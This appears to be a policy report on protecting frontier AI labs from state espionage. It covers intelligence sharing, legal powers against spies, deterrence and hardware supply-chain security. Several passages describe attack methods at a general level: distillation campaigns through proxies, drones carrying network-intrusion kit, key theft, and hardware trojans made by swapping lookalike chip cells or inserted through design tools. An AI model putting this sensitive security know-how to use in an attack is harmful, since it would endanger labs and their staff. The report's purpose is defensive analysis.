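| Tools nobody has used yet | Access to the attacker's own computers | Samples that security firms collect after the first attack |
| Names of recruited employees | Watching the recruiter, or a defector | The lab's logs and colleagues' suspicions |
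| Unpublished software flaws | Its own research, and seeing what foreign hackers use | The lab's own search for flaws |

Labs are catching up with governments fastest on software flaws. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI can now find these flaws at scale. The labs may therefore know of flaws that no government has found, but they still can't tell which flaw a foreign intelligence service has chosen to use against them.

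### From an intercept to a lab's defenders

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message between two foreign hackers. They plan to break into a frontier lab the next week through an unpublished flaw in the device that lets staff connect from home.

An analyst has to notice the message, translate it and work out which company the hackers mean. American companies count as "US persons" under the rules that protect Americans' privacy, so NSA reports normally replace a company's name with a general description. The rules allow the agency to name a firm that foreign spies are targeting, but someone has to apply the exception. If an allied service supplied the message, the NSA also needs the ally's consent before it tells anyone else.

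Officials can then remove the secret parts or brief someone at the lab who has a clearance. Analysts often prepare for the first option by writing a "tearline", a short version that officials can release at a lower level of secrecy. If nobody at the lab has the right clearance, the executive order on classified information lets an agency head share secrets with uncleared people in an emergency, to save lives or defend the homeland. It is unclear whether the theft of a model would qualify. In April 2013, when hackers were disrupting American banks' websites, the FBI instead gave dozens of bank executives one-day clearances and briefed them by video from its field offices.

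The agency's hardest decision is whether warning the lab is worth the risk to its source. If the lab blocks the attack, the hackers may realise that someone is reading their messages. Suppose the source produces ten useful warnings a year and would otherwise last another five years. If warning the lab carries a 5% chance of exposing the source, the agency would lose 2.5 future warnings on average. The lab would be furious to learn that the agency had stayed silent, but silence may be reasonable because the agency has to consider those future warnings as well as this one.

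Officials have a lot of discretion over whether to warn a company about an attacker. A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies to warn people when they learn that someone plans to kill, kidnap or seriously injure them, but it does not cover the theft of secrets. A 2013 executive order required agencies to produce unclassified reports about cyber threats to particular companies and get them to those companies quickly. It also required agencies to protect their sources, and it doesn't settle what they should do when a warning could expose one.

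Suppose officials brief the lab's security chief, who has a clearance. She can't tell her engineers what she heard, but she can order them to replace every remote-access device at the lab and call it maintenance. This broad change reveals less than disconnecting the one vulnerable device the night before the attack. Officials can also publish the flaw in an advisory that lists several others.

A response to a tip about a person is harder to disguise. If the lab removes one engineer's access, the engineer will notice, and so will the foreign officer who recruited him. The lab could instead change the access rules for his whole team, but this would disrupt the work of innocent colleagues.

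Even when officials are willing to warn a target, the target may not act on the warning. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. The call went to a technical support contractor, who wasn't sure that the caller was really from the FBI and found nothing in a quick search. The New York Times later reported that the committee's leaders did not learn of the breach until the following April. According to de Volkskrant, the Dutch had also watched this attack and had told the Americans. The warning that the contractor set aside may therefore have come from inside the attackers' own network. A frontier lab with former FBI officers on its staff would probably handle such a call better.

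### The channels in late 2026

In its statement of 8 December 2026, the NSA also said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency was answering reports about its requests on cryptography, so it had a reason to emphasise its help to the labs. It did not say what it tells them, how quickly it does so, or how many people at each company can hear it.

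In June, the president's memorandum on AI and national security told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*. The NSA also has a leading role in a voluntary programme for testing new models, and a senior official said the agency wanted access to all of them, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In that programme, the labs give information to the agency, but regular contact might still help them get warnings, because an official is more likely to share a secret with someone she already knows.

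In July the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services tell each other about software flaws. The president had ordered the NSA and other agencies to arrange it. The group may stop hackers from using a flaw that an AI model has already found, but it isn't meant to warn a lab that a foreign service is recruiting its staff. Officials have also left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, out of public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) said this could hinder work with the companies that run essential services.

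Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where competing companies pool warnings and receive some from the government. The administration proposed one for AI in July 2025. That November, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, called for the government to make sure AI companies had seats in it. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues still recommended establishing one, and there was no public sign by early December that it had opened. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does some of this work, but Gekker and colleagues describe gaps in its membership and in how much detail members share on security.

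Another proposal is to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to a range of federal services. The designation could also make it easier for the government to sponsor clearances for a few people at each lab.

### What one advisory added

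Outsiders can't read the NSA's private briefings, but in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and list many of the American models that these companies copied from. They describe "transfer stations", which are proxy services that hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share. They advise labs to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to make small changes to their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

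A lab could learn much of this from its own records. It sees the questions sent from a suspicious account, but not what happens to the answers. The agencies, however, claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that the companies check the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. They also think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies don't say where they got this information. It may come from secret intelligence, but they could also have got it from the labs or worked it out from public evidence.

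The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models they list for that period include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. They may have got the dates wrong, or they may mean later versions of R1 and V3. A public advisory reaches many more defenders than a private briefing, but a briefing would let a lab's engineers ask the analysts about the discrepancy.

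The labs had also voiced their suspicions long before the public advisory. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed suspicious bulk use of OpenAI's service the previous autumn. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026. The advisory came 20 months after OpenAI's statement, though the agencies may have warned the companies privately much sooner.

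### The law that shields companies

Companies that share warnings worry about lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government, and exempts this sharing from antitrust law. On 8 December 2026 the law was three days from expiring. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill* that the House had just introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend it, and that the law had already lapsed several times in two years.

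An earlier stopgap set the 11 December deadline, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Business groups want Congress to renew the law for ten years through the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The Trump administration has also called for a longer renewal. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that he insists any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier.

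If the liability shield lapsed, the NSA could still brief a lab, because the shield covers what companies share. But the lab might not be able to reply. If a briefing led its engineers to find an intruder, its lawyers might hesitate to let them send the details to a competitor.

The law also fits some of the labs' problems badly. It does not treat an act as a cyber threat if the act "solely" violates consumer terms of service. A distillation campaign that uses false identities and evades blocks arguably does more than that, but a cautious lawyer might not rely on that argument. The law is also about technical data, so it gives little protection to a lab that wants to warn its rivals about a job applicant it suspects of spying. If the suspicion is wrong, the applicant could sue for defamation.

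### What companies see first

Privacy law keeps the NSA from freely monitoring networks inside the United States, and foreign hackers exploit this by renting American servers. Companies can see what happens on their own systems and, if they sell security or cloud services, on their customers' systems too. Microsoft said in 2025 that it processed more than 100 trillion security signals a day, though it did not define a signal very precisely. No government agency has a comparable view of ordinary American businesses.

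In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that Russian hackers had hidden a backdoor in software from SolarWinds, a supplier of network tools. FireEye had started investigating after someone registered a second phone to an employee's account. By December the hackers had broken into nine federal agencies without the government noticing. Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, told senators that his agency could not see all the relevant activity because some of it took place inside the United States.

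AI companies can observe some hackers directly, because those hackers use their products. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to the model, so it could see how they worked in more detail than most companies can. It published an account of the attacks two months later.

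Labs' threat reports mostly describe people misusing their models, and contain much less about attempts to steal from the labs themselves. One exception involves a Chinese group that emailed OpenAI staff in 2024. The group posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem and attached a file that would have given it control of the recipient's computer. Proofpoint, an email security company, described the campaign in May, having found fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. In October, OpenAI said its filters had kept the emails out of its staff's work inboxes. OpenAI had also received a tip from a source it considered credible, but it did not say whether the source was a company or a government.

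Companies can also detect some would-be insiders. Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. These operatives apply to many companies at once and reuse the same methods, so an employer that receives enough applications can learn to recognise them. This does not help against an officer who spends two years befriending a single researcher, because the officer leaves no such pattern.

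Commercial warnings about hacking have the same weakness. If hackers use a tool against 20 companies, the first victim's records can help protect the other 19. Routine state operations often reuse tools because building new ones is expensive, so a lab aiming for SL4 can learn a lot from attacks on others. But a state that has made one lab its top priority can afford to build a tool for that lab alone. Nobody else will have seen the tool, so only people watching the attacker could give advance warning, and they may miss it too.

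### A name that Twitter did not have

In late 2015, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter that one of its engineers, Ali Alzabarah, was growing close to Saudi intelligence operatives, the New York Times reported in 2018. According to American prosecutors, he had looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users since that May, including critics of the Saudi government. Twitter questioned him on 2 December, took his laptop and put him on leave. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family.

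In this case, Twitter learned from a government warning that a particular employee was in contact with a foreign service, which the company would have struggled to discover by any lawful means. But it needed the warning partly because it had not checked its own logs, which recorded what he did. His job was to keep the site running and did not require him to read users' private data, so a program that compared employees' searches with their duties might have caught him within weeks.

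A frontier lab that closely monitors access to its weights should need such warnings less often. They would still matter if a senior researcher with full access passed on algorithmic insights in conversation, without copying any files, because that would leave no record in the lab's logs.

### Law, trust and habit

Companies have good sources of their own on the tools and flaws that attackers have already used, and labs sometimes learn of an attack before the government does. But mostly only governments can learn attackers' plans in advance or the names of staff they have recruited, because finding these out usually requires spying that the law forbids to companies. Such intelligence is a small part of threat intelligence, but it matters most at SL5.

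Once the government has the information, the law is a much weaker obstacle to sharing it. Officials can declassify a report, or they can brief someone with a clearance and, in some emergencies, someone without one. The one-day clearances for bank executives show that officials can act quickly when they want to. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials repeatedly published fresh intelligence about Russian plans, which they would normally have kept secret.

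Trust is a bigger problem for the most valuable secrets. The leading labs are still at about SL3, so an agency might reasonably fear that a foreign service was already reading their messages and would see the warning too. The labs that most need secret warnings may also be the riskiest to send them to. The labs, in turn, have doubts about letting an agency learn their weaknesses, because it belongs to the same government that may regulate them or punish them over a contract.

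For less sensitive warnings, the main obstacle seems to be habit. Gekker and colleagues think the people involved already understand the problem but lack institutions and technical systems for sharing information quickly. Some remedies are cheap. A lab can give the FBI the number of someone who answers at night, agree on a way to check that a caller is genuine, and decide in advance which systems it will shut down if an official asks it to act without explaining why.

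## What only a government may do to spies and intruders

Knowing that a foreign intelligence officer is recruiting an engineer is of little use unless someone can act on it. The lab can deal with the engineer, whom it employs, but dealing with the officer takes legal powers that companies don't have. In several cases, it would be a crime for a company to imitate those powers.

### The powers and their private limits

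| Power | Legal basis in the United States | What a lab may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting communications | Wiretap Act (1968) for crimes; Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) for foreign agents | Monitor its own networks and devices, if staff have agreed |
| Searching homes | A warrant under the Fourth Amendment, or an order from the foreign intelligence court | Search its own offices and company laptops |
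| Running double agents | Executive Order 12333 (1981), which puts the FBI in charge of counterintelligence at home and the CIA abroad | Plant fake files in its own systems; help with an FBI operation |
| Arrest | Criminal laws such as the Economic Espionage Act (1996) and the ban on acting as an undeclared foreign agent | Dismiss the person, sue, report to the FBI |
| Expelling diplomats | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) | Keep them out of its buildings |
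| Sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Refuse to deal with someone |
| Spying abroad | National Security Act (1947) and Executive Order 12333 | Search public records; buy commercial data |
| Breaking into an attacker's systems | Warrants for the FBI; a statute on military cyber operations for Cyber Command | Block the attacker; ask a host or a court to shut down a server |
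| Stopping drones | A 2018 law that Congress widened in 2025 | Watch for drones and call the police |

A lab can't hire a private detective to do what is listed in the first row, which only the state may do. Tapping a phone or bugging a room without permission is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is charged under this law, which also prohibits OpenAI from bugging his home.

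Within its own systems, though, a lab can often see more than the FBI can. Once staff have consented, the company may monitor what they do on its laptops at any time, while an FBI agent would normally need a court order. This advantage does not extend to employees' own phones.

A company can also use some of the state's force by going to court. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it can ask a federal judge to have officers seize stolen secrets before the thief knows about the case, though judges grant this only in extraordinary circumstances. Microsoft has used civil lawsuits to take over web addresses that hackers rely on, including 42 sites it took from a Chinese group in 2021. A judge is part of the government, but any company may file a lawsuit, even one that has fallen out with the Pentagon, so the courts are safer to depend on than the goodwill of an intelligence agency.

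### Breaking into the attacker's computers

A lab that traces its stolen weights to a rented server may not break in and delete them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter another person's computer without permission. It exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a company trying to recover its own property. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company use "defensive measures" only on its own systems or those of someone who consents, and it excludes measures that break into or damage anyone else's.

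There are good reasons for the ban. State hackers usually work through other people's machines, so the server might belong to a hospital. If it were in China, Beijing might treat the break-in as an attack by the United States.

Policy has moved in the companies' favour faster than the law has. The White House's March 2026 national cyber strategy promised incentives for companies to help find and disrupt hostile networks, but it could not change the law. Congress had by then passed none of the "hacking back" bills introduced since 2017. A House bill from August 2025 would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let privateers attack enemy ships, and use them against cybercriminals. Even under such a law, a lab would need a licence from the president before it could act.

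The ban probably hurts labs less than it seems to, because a counterattack would usually come too late. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, two terabytes of weights would leave a data centre in about 27 minutes, and the thief could then copy them anywhere. If the lab had capped outgoing data at 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, long enough for the lab to notice and cut the connection itself, and for the FBI to get a warrant for the server.

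### Drones

A drone can film a screen through a window or carry radio equipment to a roof. In 2022 the security researcher Greg Linares described how someone had landed two drones on the roof of an American investment firm, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

The firm could not lawfully have shot the drones down. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can bring up to 20 years in prison. Jamming a drone's radio link is also illegal. Until recently only a few federal departments could stop drones. In December 2025 Congress extended the power to state and local police who have had federal training and use approved equipment, but not to companies. A lab's protection against drones therefore depends partly on whether the local police have trained officers.

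A lab can mostly protect itself from spying drones without this power. A room with no windows and no wireless devices, which the draft SL5 standard requires for the most secret work, leaves a drone very little to collect. Walls protect less well against a drone that carries explosives to a data centre's cooling plant.

### Four recent cases

The case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began with the company's own records. From May 2022 he copied material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google missed this for 19 months. In December 2023 it noticed further uploads and questioned him. He said he had only wanted a record of his own work, signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

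Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. It locked his laptop and cut off his access, but it couldn't search his home or keep him off the plane. The FBI searched the home on 6 January 2024, the day before the flight. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he had been secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft and later added economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on 14 counts in January 2026.

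OpenAI did more of the investigation itself. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on 30 September the company found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it had come from. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed an engineer near the room about six times that month, although he wasn't authorised to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or source code.

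The state was needed to arrest the engineer and look into his life outside the office. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought tickets home for the engineer's family, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports. OpenAI could not lawfully compel anyone to hand over such information.

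Even with these powers, the government has not yet shown whom Alfozan was working for, if anyone. He faces no spying charge. In November his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, and a judge released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports.

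*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that the case began when a man followed a Palantir employee's car for nearly 30 miles from the company's Palo Alto office, until she called 911 and found a police patrol. Police traced the man's car to Igor D'iu, a Russian who claimed he had wanted to ask her on a date. Palantir supplied footage of the same car outside its office on earlier days. D'iu left California on his handlers' orders and came back several weeks later.

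The FBI intercepted forged identity papers being mailed to D'iu from Kyrgyzstan, which Palantir could not lawfully have done itself. The FBI then searched his home and found files on Palantir employees. He had allegedly also photographed staff laptops in cafés, where Palantir could have forbidden its staff to work, and carried wireless equipment that his handlers controlled remotely. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) lists charges that include interstate stalking and acting as a foreign agent.

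In the Nvidia affair, the government seems to have had suspicions before the company's chief executive did. *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) cites reports that American intelligence tracked a businesswoman's contacts with China's main spy agency while she was in a relationship with him. The chief executive says he had no idea that officials suspected her until he read it in the New York Times. The investigation described in the article is into whether the woman broke the law on registering as a foreign agent, although the headline says it is into Nvidia.

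Nvidia's board opened its own inquiry, according to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*. The directors could question their chief executive and remove him by majority vote, but they could not put the woman under surveillance.

A counterintelligence expert asks in The Conversation's *Congress ignoring biggest question in the Trump pal scandal* (2026) why the FBI and CIA did not step in. Officials may have wanted to protect a source, or the evidence may have been weaker at the time. The FBI sometimes warns people in this position. In about 2015, it told a congressman that a woman who had raised money for his campaign was a suspected Chinese agent, and he broke off contact. If the chief executive's account is right, the government had a power that Nvidia lacked and did not use it in time.

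### Catching a spy before he leaves

In three of the four cases, the company or its staff noticed something before the government did. But most of these cases ended in criminal charges, and the FBI has good reasons to keep quiet about spies it is still watching, so the public record probably understates how often the government finds spies first. In 2025, for instance, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with acting for China's Ministry of State Security. The FBI said they had tried to recruit American service members and had used dead drops (hidden places for leaving money or messages), activities that no employer's logs would have recorded.

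The cases also show why a company should call the FBI before it confronts a suspect. Google questioned Ding first, and he nearly got away. Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer, flew to Saudi Arabia the day after his employer questioned him. Prosecutors charged him four years later (Justice Department, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*), but he was out of their reach. OpenAI referred its case to the FBI, and agents arrested the suspect nine days after the device turned up.

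Sometimes the government delays an arrest. In 2017 a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing, and then began asking him about jet engines. The FBI approached the company and the engineer, who agreed to cooperate. Under the FBI's direction, the engineer sent Xu a harmless document with GE's confidentiality warning on it, and later a doctored list of the files on his laptop. Xu travelled to Belgium in April 2018 to meet him, and Belgian police arrested Xu there. An American court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

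GE supplied the engineer and the documents, and kept the operation secret. A company that tried this alone might have fooled Xu for a while, but it could not have had him arrested in Belgium or extradited. It might also have ruined an FBI investigation it knew nothing about. An employee who took instructions from a foreign intelligence officer without the FBI's knowledge would have risked prosecution.

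### Threatening the state behind the spy

Arresting Xu did not punish the Chinese government. Deterrence means persuading a government not to attack, either because the attack would probably fail or because the response would hurt. A lab can try to make attacks fail, but it cannot threaten a response that would hurt a government.

Government penalties and a lab's own security can together deter a theft that neither would deter alone. Suppose a model's weights are worth $10 billion to a foreign state, and an operation to steal them would cost $1 billion and have a 50% chance of success. The state can expect to gain $4 billion. If the lab improves its security until the chance of success is 20%, the expected gain falls to $1 billion, so the attack is still worthwhile. A 25% chance that the United States imposes penalties costing the attacker $6 billion, whether or not the theft succeeds, would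 turn that gain into an expected loss of $0.5 billion. With the lab's original security, the same penalties would still leave the attacker with an expected gain of $2.5 billion.

Labs also help make the threat of punishment believable, because a government can't punish a theft that nobody has noticed, and a lab's logs may be the only evidence that one took place.

Gekker and colleagues' field-wide agenda ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance, with a score of 46.89 against 46.75 for sharing intelligence with labs. If everyone gave whole-number ratings, the published figures imply that only nine of the 14 workshop participants rated deterrence. Four gave it the top mark of 5, but three gave it a 3 or lower. Twelve rated intelligence sharing, and only one gave it less than a 4. Deterrence came first because some experts thought it extremely important, but they agreed much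 more widely about intelligence sharing.

Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, mostly secret policy on how the United States would respond to different attacks on AI companies, plus a shorter public statement that leaves some doubt about the details. Responses might include sanctions and diplomatic measures. No office is in charge of writing such a policy. They think the government can usually identify who was behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public, which helps the attacker deny responsibility. They also worry that a prominent warning against attacking the labs would advertise how valuable the labs are and how easy they are to steal from.

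### Has anyone ever deterred a spy?

Sceptics can point to a long record of failure to deter state spying. All major powers spy, including the United States, so an American president cannot easily call spying intolerable. After the theft of the government's personnel files in 2015, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that one had to "salute the Chinese" for it. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats, partly over the SolarWinds hack. Less than three years later, the Russian service responsible for the hack stole Microsoft executives' emails.

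Governments also weigh threats of punishment against other interests. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the US had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone companies, to avoid upsetting a trade truce. Even a long prison sentence can be cut short by negotiation. Xu went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024, about six and a half years after his arrest.

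The best evidence on the other side is from 2015, when American officials revealed that they were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking of companies. That September, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye, which followed 72 groups it suspected of working from China, counted about 60 break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the army had contributed. By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken its promise.

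This suggests that pressure can reduce some kinds of theft for a few years, which may matter a lot to a lab whose models are obsolete within a year or two. But the agreement covered only commercial theft, not ordinary espionage, so China could argue that a frontier model with military uses is as legitimate a target for its spies as a fighter jet.

Governments have had more lasting success by making spying harder than by threatening to punish it. In 1971 Britain expelled or barred 105 Soviet officials, and the KGB struggled to operate there for years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled more than 400 officials they considered spies, according to MI5, Britain's security service. Russia then relied more on amateurs recruited online. Martin reports that the FBI said D'iu's case was consistent with Russia's increasing use of such "disposable agents". He was easier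 to catch than a trained officer, having searched for employees' home addresses through accounts in his own name.

Expulsions don't stop a hacker who works from an office in Beijing, so they protect a lab's staff more than its network. A threat of retaliation may be more useful against sabotage than against theft. Governments see the destruction of a data centre as much closer to an act of war than the theft of a file is, so an American threat to respond to sabotage would be easier to believe.

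## Whether a trustworthy hardware supply chain can be bought

A state can sabotage a data centre before it opens by tampering with the equipment on its way there. The most valuable target is the accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and running a model, such as Nvidia's Blackwell or Google's TPU. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warns that states target accelerators and servers to install backdoors. It also argues that the rush for AI hardware has made the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured.

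### From design to rack

Many companies handle an accelerator before a lab switches it on, and each step gives a state a different opportunity.

| Step | What happens | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers describe the circuit in code, and software turns it into a layout | Add a hidden circuit through an employee, a bought-in block or the software |
| Hand-off and masks | The designer sends the layout to a foundry (a contract chip factory), which needs masks, the stencils for printing the circuit | Swap a few components in the file |
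| Fabrication | The foundry prints the circuit on silicon | Change the process so that some transistors misbehave |
| Packaging | A plant joins the chip to its memory | Substitute a tampered part |
| Board assembly | A factory mounts the chips on a circuit board and loads firmware, the built-in software | Add a component or alter the firmware |
| Shipping | Freight companies move the servers | Open the box, change something and reseal it |
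| Installation | Contractors connect power, cooling and cables | Fit a tampered cable or part |

The public evidence of tampering is strongest for shipping. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing implants and sending it on. Cisco, whose boxes appeared in a photograph among the documents, later began shipping some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected to the customer. A lab can have its servers shipped the same way, or send its own guards to collect them.

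Evidence for tampering in factories is weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly shown one of the boards.

A state may be able to steal a lab's weights without altering a chip, by copying the secret key that the factory gives each accelerator to prove its identity. A thief with the key could make another machine pass for a genuine accelerator, and the lab's software might then send the weights to that machine. Inspecting the chip would not reveal the theft, because copying a key leaves no mark on it. In 2015 The Intercept reported that American and British spies had stolen phone SIM card keys from the manufacturer Gemalto. The company agreed that the agencies had probably hacked it, but denied losing keys on a large scale.

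### What testing can miss

A lab can run test calculations on every chip it receives, but a hidden circuit may do nothing until a particular signal or date activates it. Guo and Tomlinson note that many chips with accidental defects already pass the factory's tests. A saboteur would also design the circuit to avoid detection.

The alternative is to look inside the chips by grinding or etching them and photographing them under an electron microscope, which destroys them. Imaging a chip in enough detail without destroying it currently requires a particle accelerator, so inspectors check only a sample.

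Sampling works better the more chips the attacker has altered. Suppose a lab buys 100,000 accelerators and a state has altered 100 of them in transit. If the lab destroys 500 at random, it has only a 39% chance of picking at least one altered chip. To reach 95%, it would have to destroy nearly 3,000, or 3% of the order. At $30,000 each, that would cost about $90 million, which a rich lab could pay. If the state changed the masks instead, every chip would carry the alteration and a single sample would contain it.

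The inspector still has to recognise the change. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied microscope images of four chips from successive generations of manufacturing. Designers build chips from a library of standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple operation. In all four libraries, they found pairs of cells that did different things but looked the same in the images. In most pairs, one cell's output was the opposite of the other's. By swapping such cells, they designed a backdoor that gives a program control it should not have over a small processor. Someone with access to the foundry's files could make this kind of swap alone.

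The newest of the four chips used a 28-nanometre process, which is more than a decade old. Its cell library had the most lookalikes, so the problem may be worse in current accelerators, but the study did not test any. More expensive microscopy might distinguish some of the pairs. A cheaper remedy is to leave the lookalike cells out of the design, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on speed or chip area. A lab that commissions its own chip can ask for this.

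Comparing a chip with its layout doesn't help if the attacker got into the design itself, because a backdoor in the layout will appear in both. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on a tool that turns a neural network into a circuit. The researchers added malicious logic while the tool was generating hardware code, and none of the tool's checks caught it. On a small test board, the circuit gave wrong answers at nearly normal speed, although the network's weights were unchanged.

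Automated searches of the design are not yet a reliable defence. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, hid suspicious patterns in industrial-scale circuits, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The patterns were harmless imitations designed to be hard to detect, so the result is better evidence of the detectors' limits than of how often real attackers would succeed.

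### What a lab can order

Thiergart and colleagues list the features that accelerators would need at SL5. In the table, the host is the ordinary computer that sends work to the accelerator.

| Feature | What it should stop | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust: a protected circuit that holds the identity key and checks firmware | Fake chips and altered firmware | Blackwell has one |
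| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | A hacked host reading the weights | Blackwell relies on the host's processor |
| Encrypted links between chips | Someone tapping the connections | Rubin, Blackwell's successor, encrypts them across a whole rack |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | Someone opening or probing the chip | Commercial designs do not aim to stop physical attacks |
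| Checks on how operations combine | Harmless-looking steps that together leak the weights | Missing from the products the draft considers |

Nvidia's own documents make the reliance on the host explicit. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that customers need particular Intel or AMD processors to use the protection. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that they could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems by connecting less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. They could then fake the proof that an Nvidia accelerator was running in its protected mode. RAND's SL1 amateur could afford the equipment, but would also need skill and time alone with the server.

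Nvidia's Rubin system, announced in January 2026, closes part of the gap. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 processors. Nvidia also offers AI labs a version for dedicated machines, meant to protect the model weights from the company that runs the data centre. The processors are inside the protected area, so a compromised one would probably still be dangerous. But Nvidia now makes the processors too, so the lab has one fewer company to trust.

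Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the protection works from scattered documents and experiments on the only component whose code Nvidia had published, and some of the rest is guesswork. A customer that spends billions of dollars could demand to see more under a confidentiality agreement.

Thiergart and colleagues also want labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The testers would try to read protected memory from the host and load unsigned firmware. These tests can show that a feature works, but not that an attacker has no other way into the chip. The draft warns that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection, so a lab that buys every feature in the table must still trust the factory.

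### Paying early

Designers settle a chip's main features before tapeout, when they send the finished layout to the foundry, so the draft recommends that labs approach chip makers early. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their 2028 or 2029 target.

Nvidia's 2025 roadmap scheduled the generation after Rubin for 2028. If a design takes about three years, that generation's main features were probably settled by late 2026. A lab that offered Nvidia an extra $1 billion in 2027 might get more chips and better access to engineers, but it probably couldn't get a new kind of memory isolation until about 2030.

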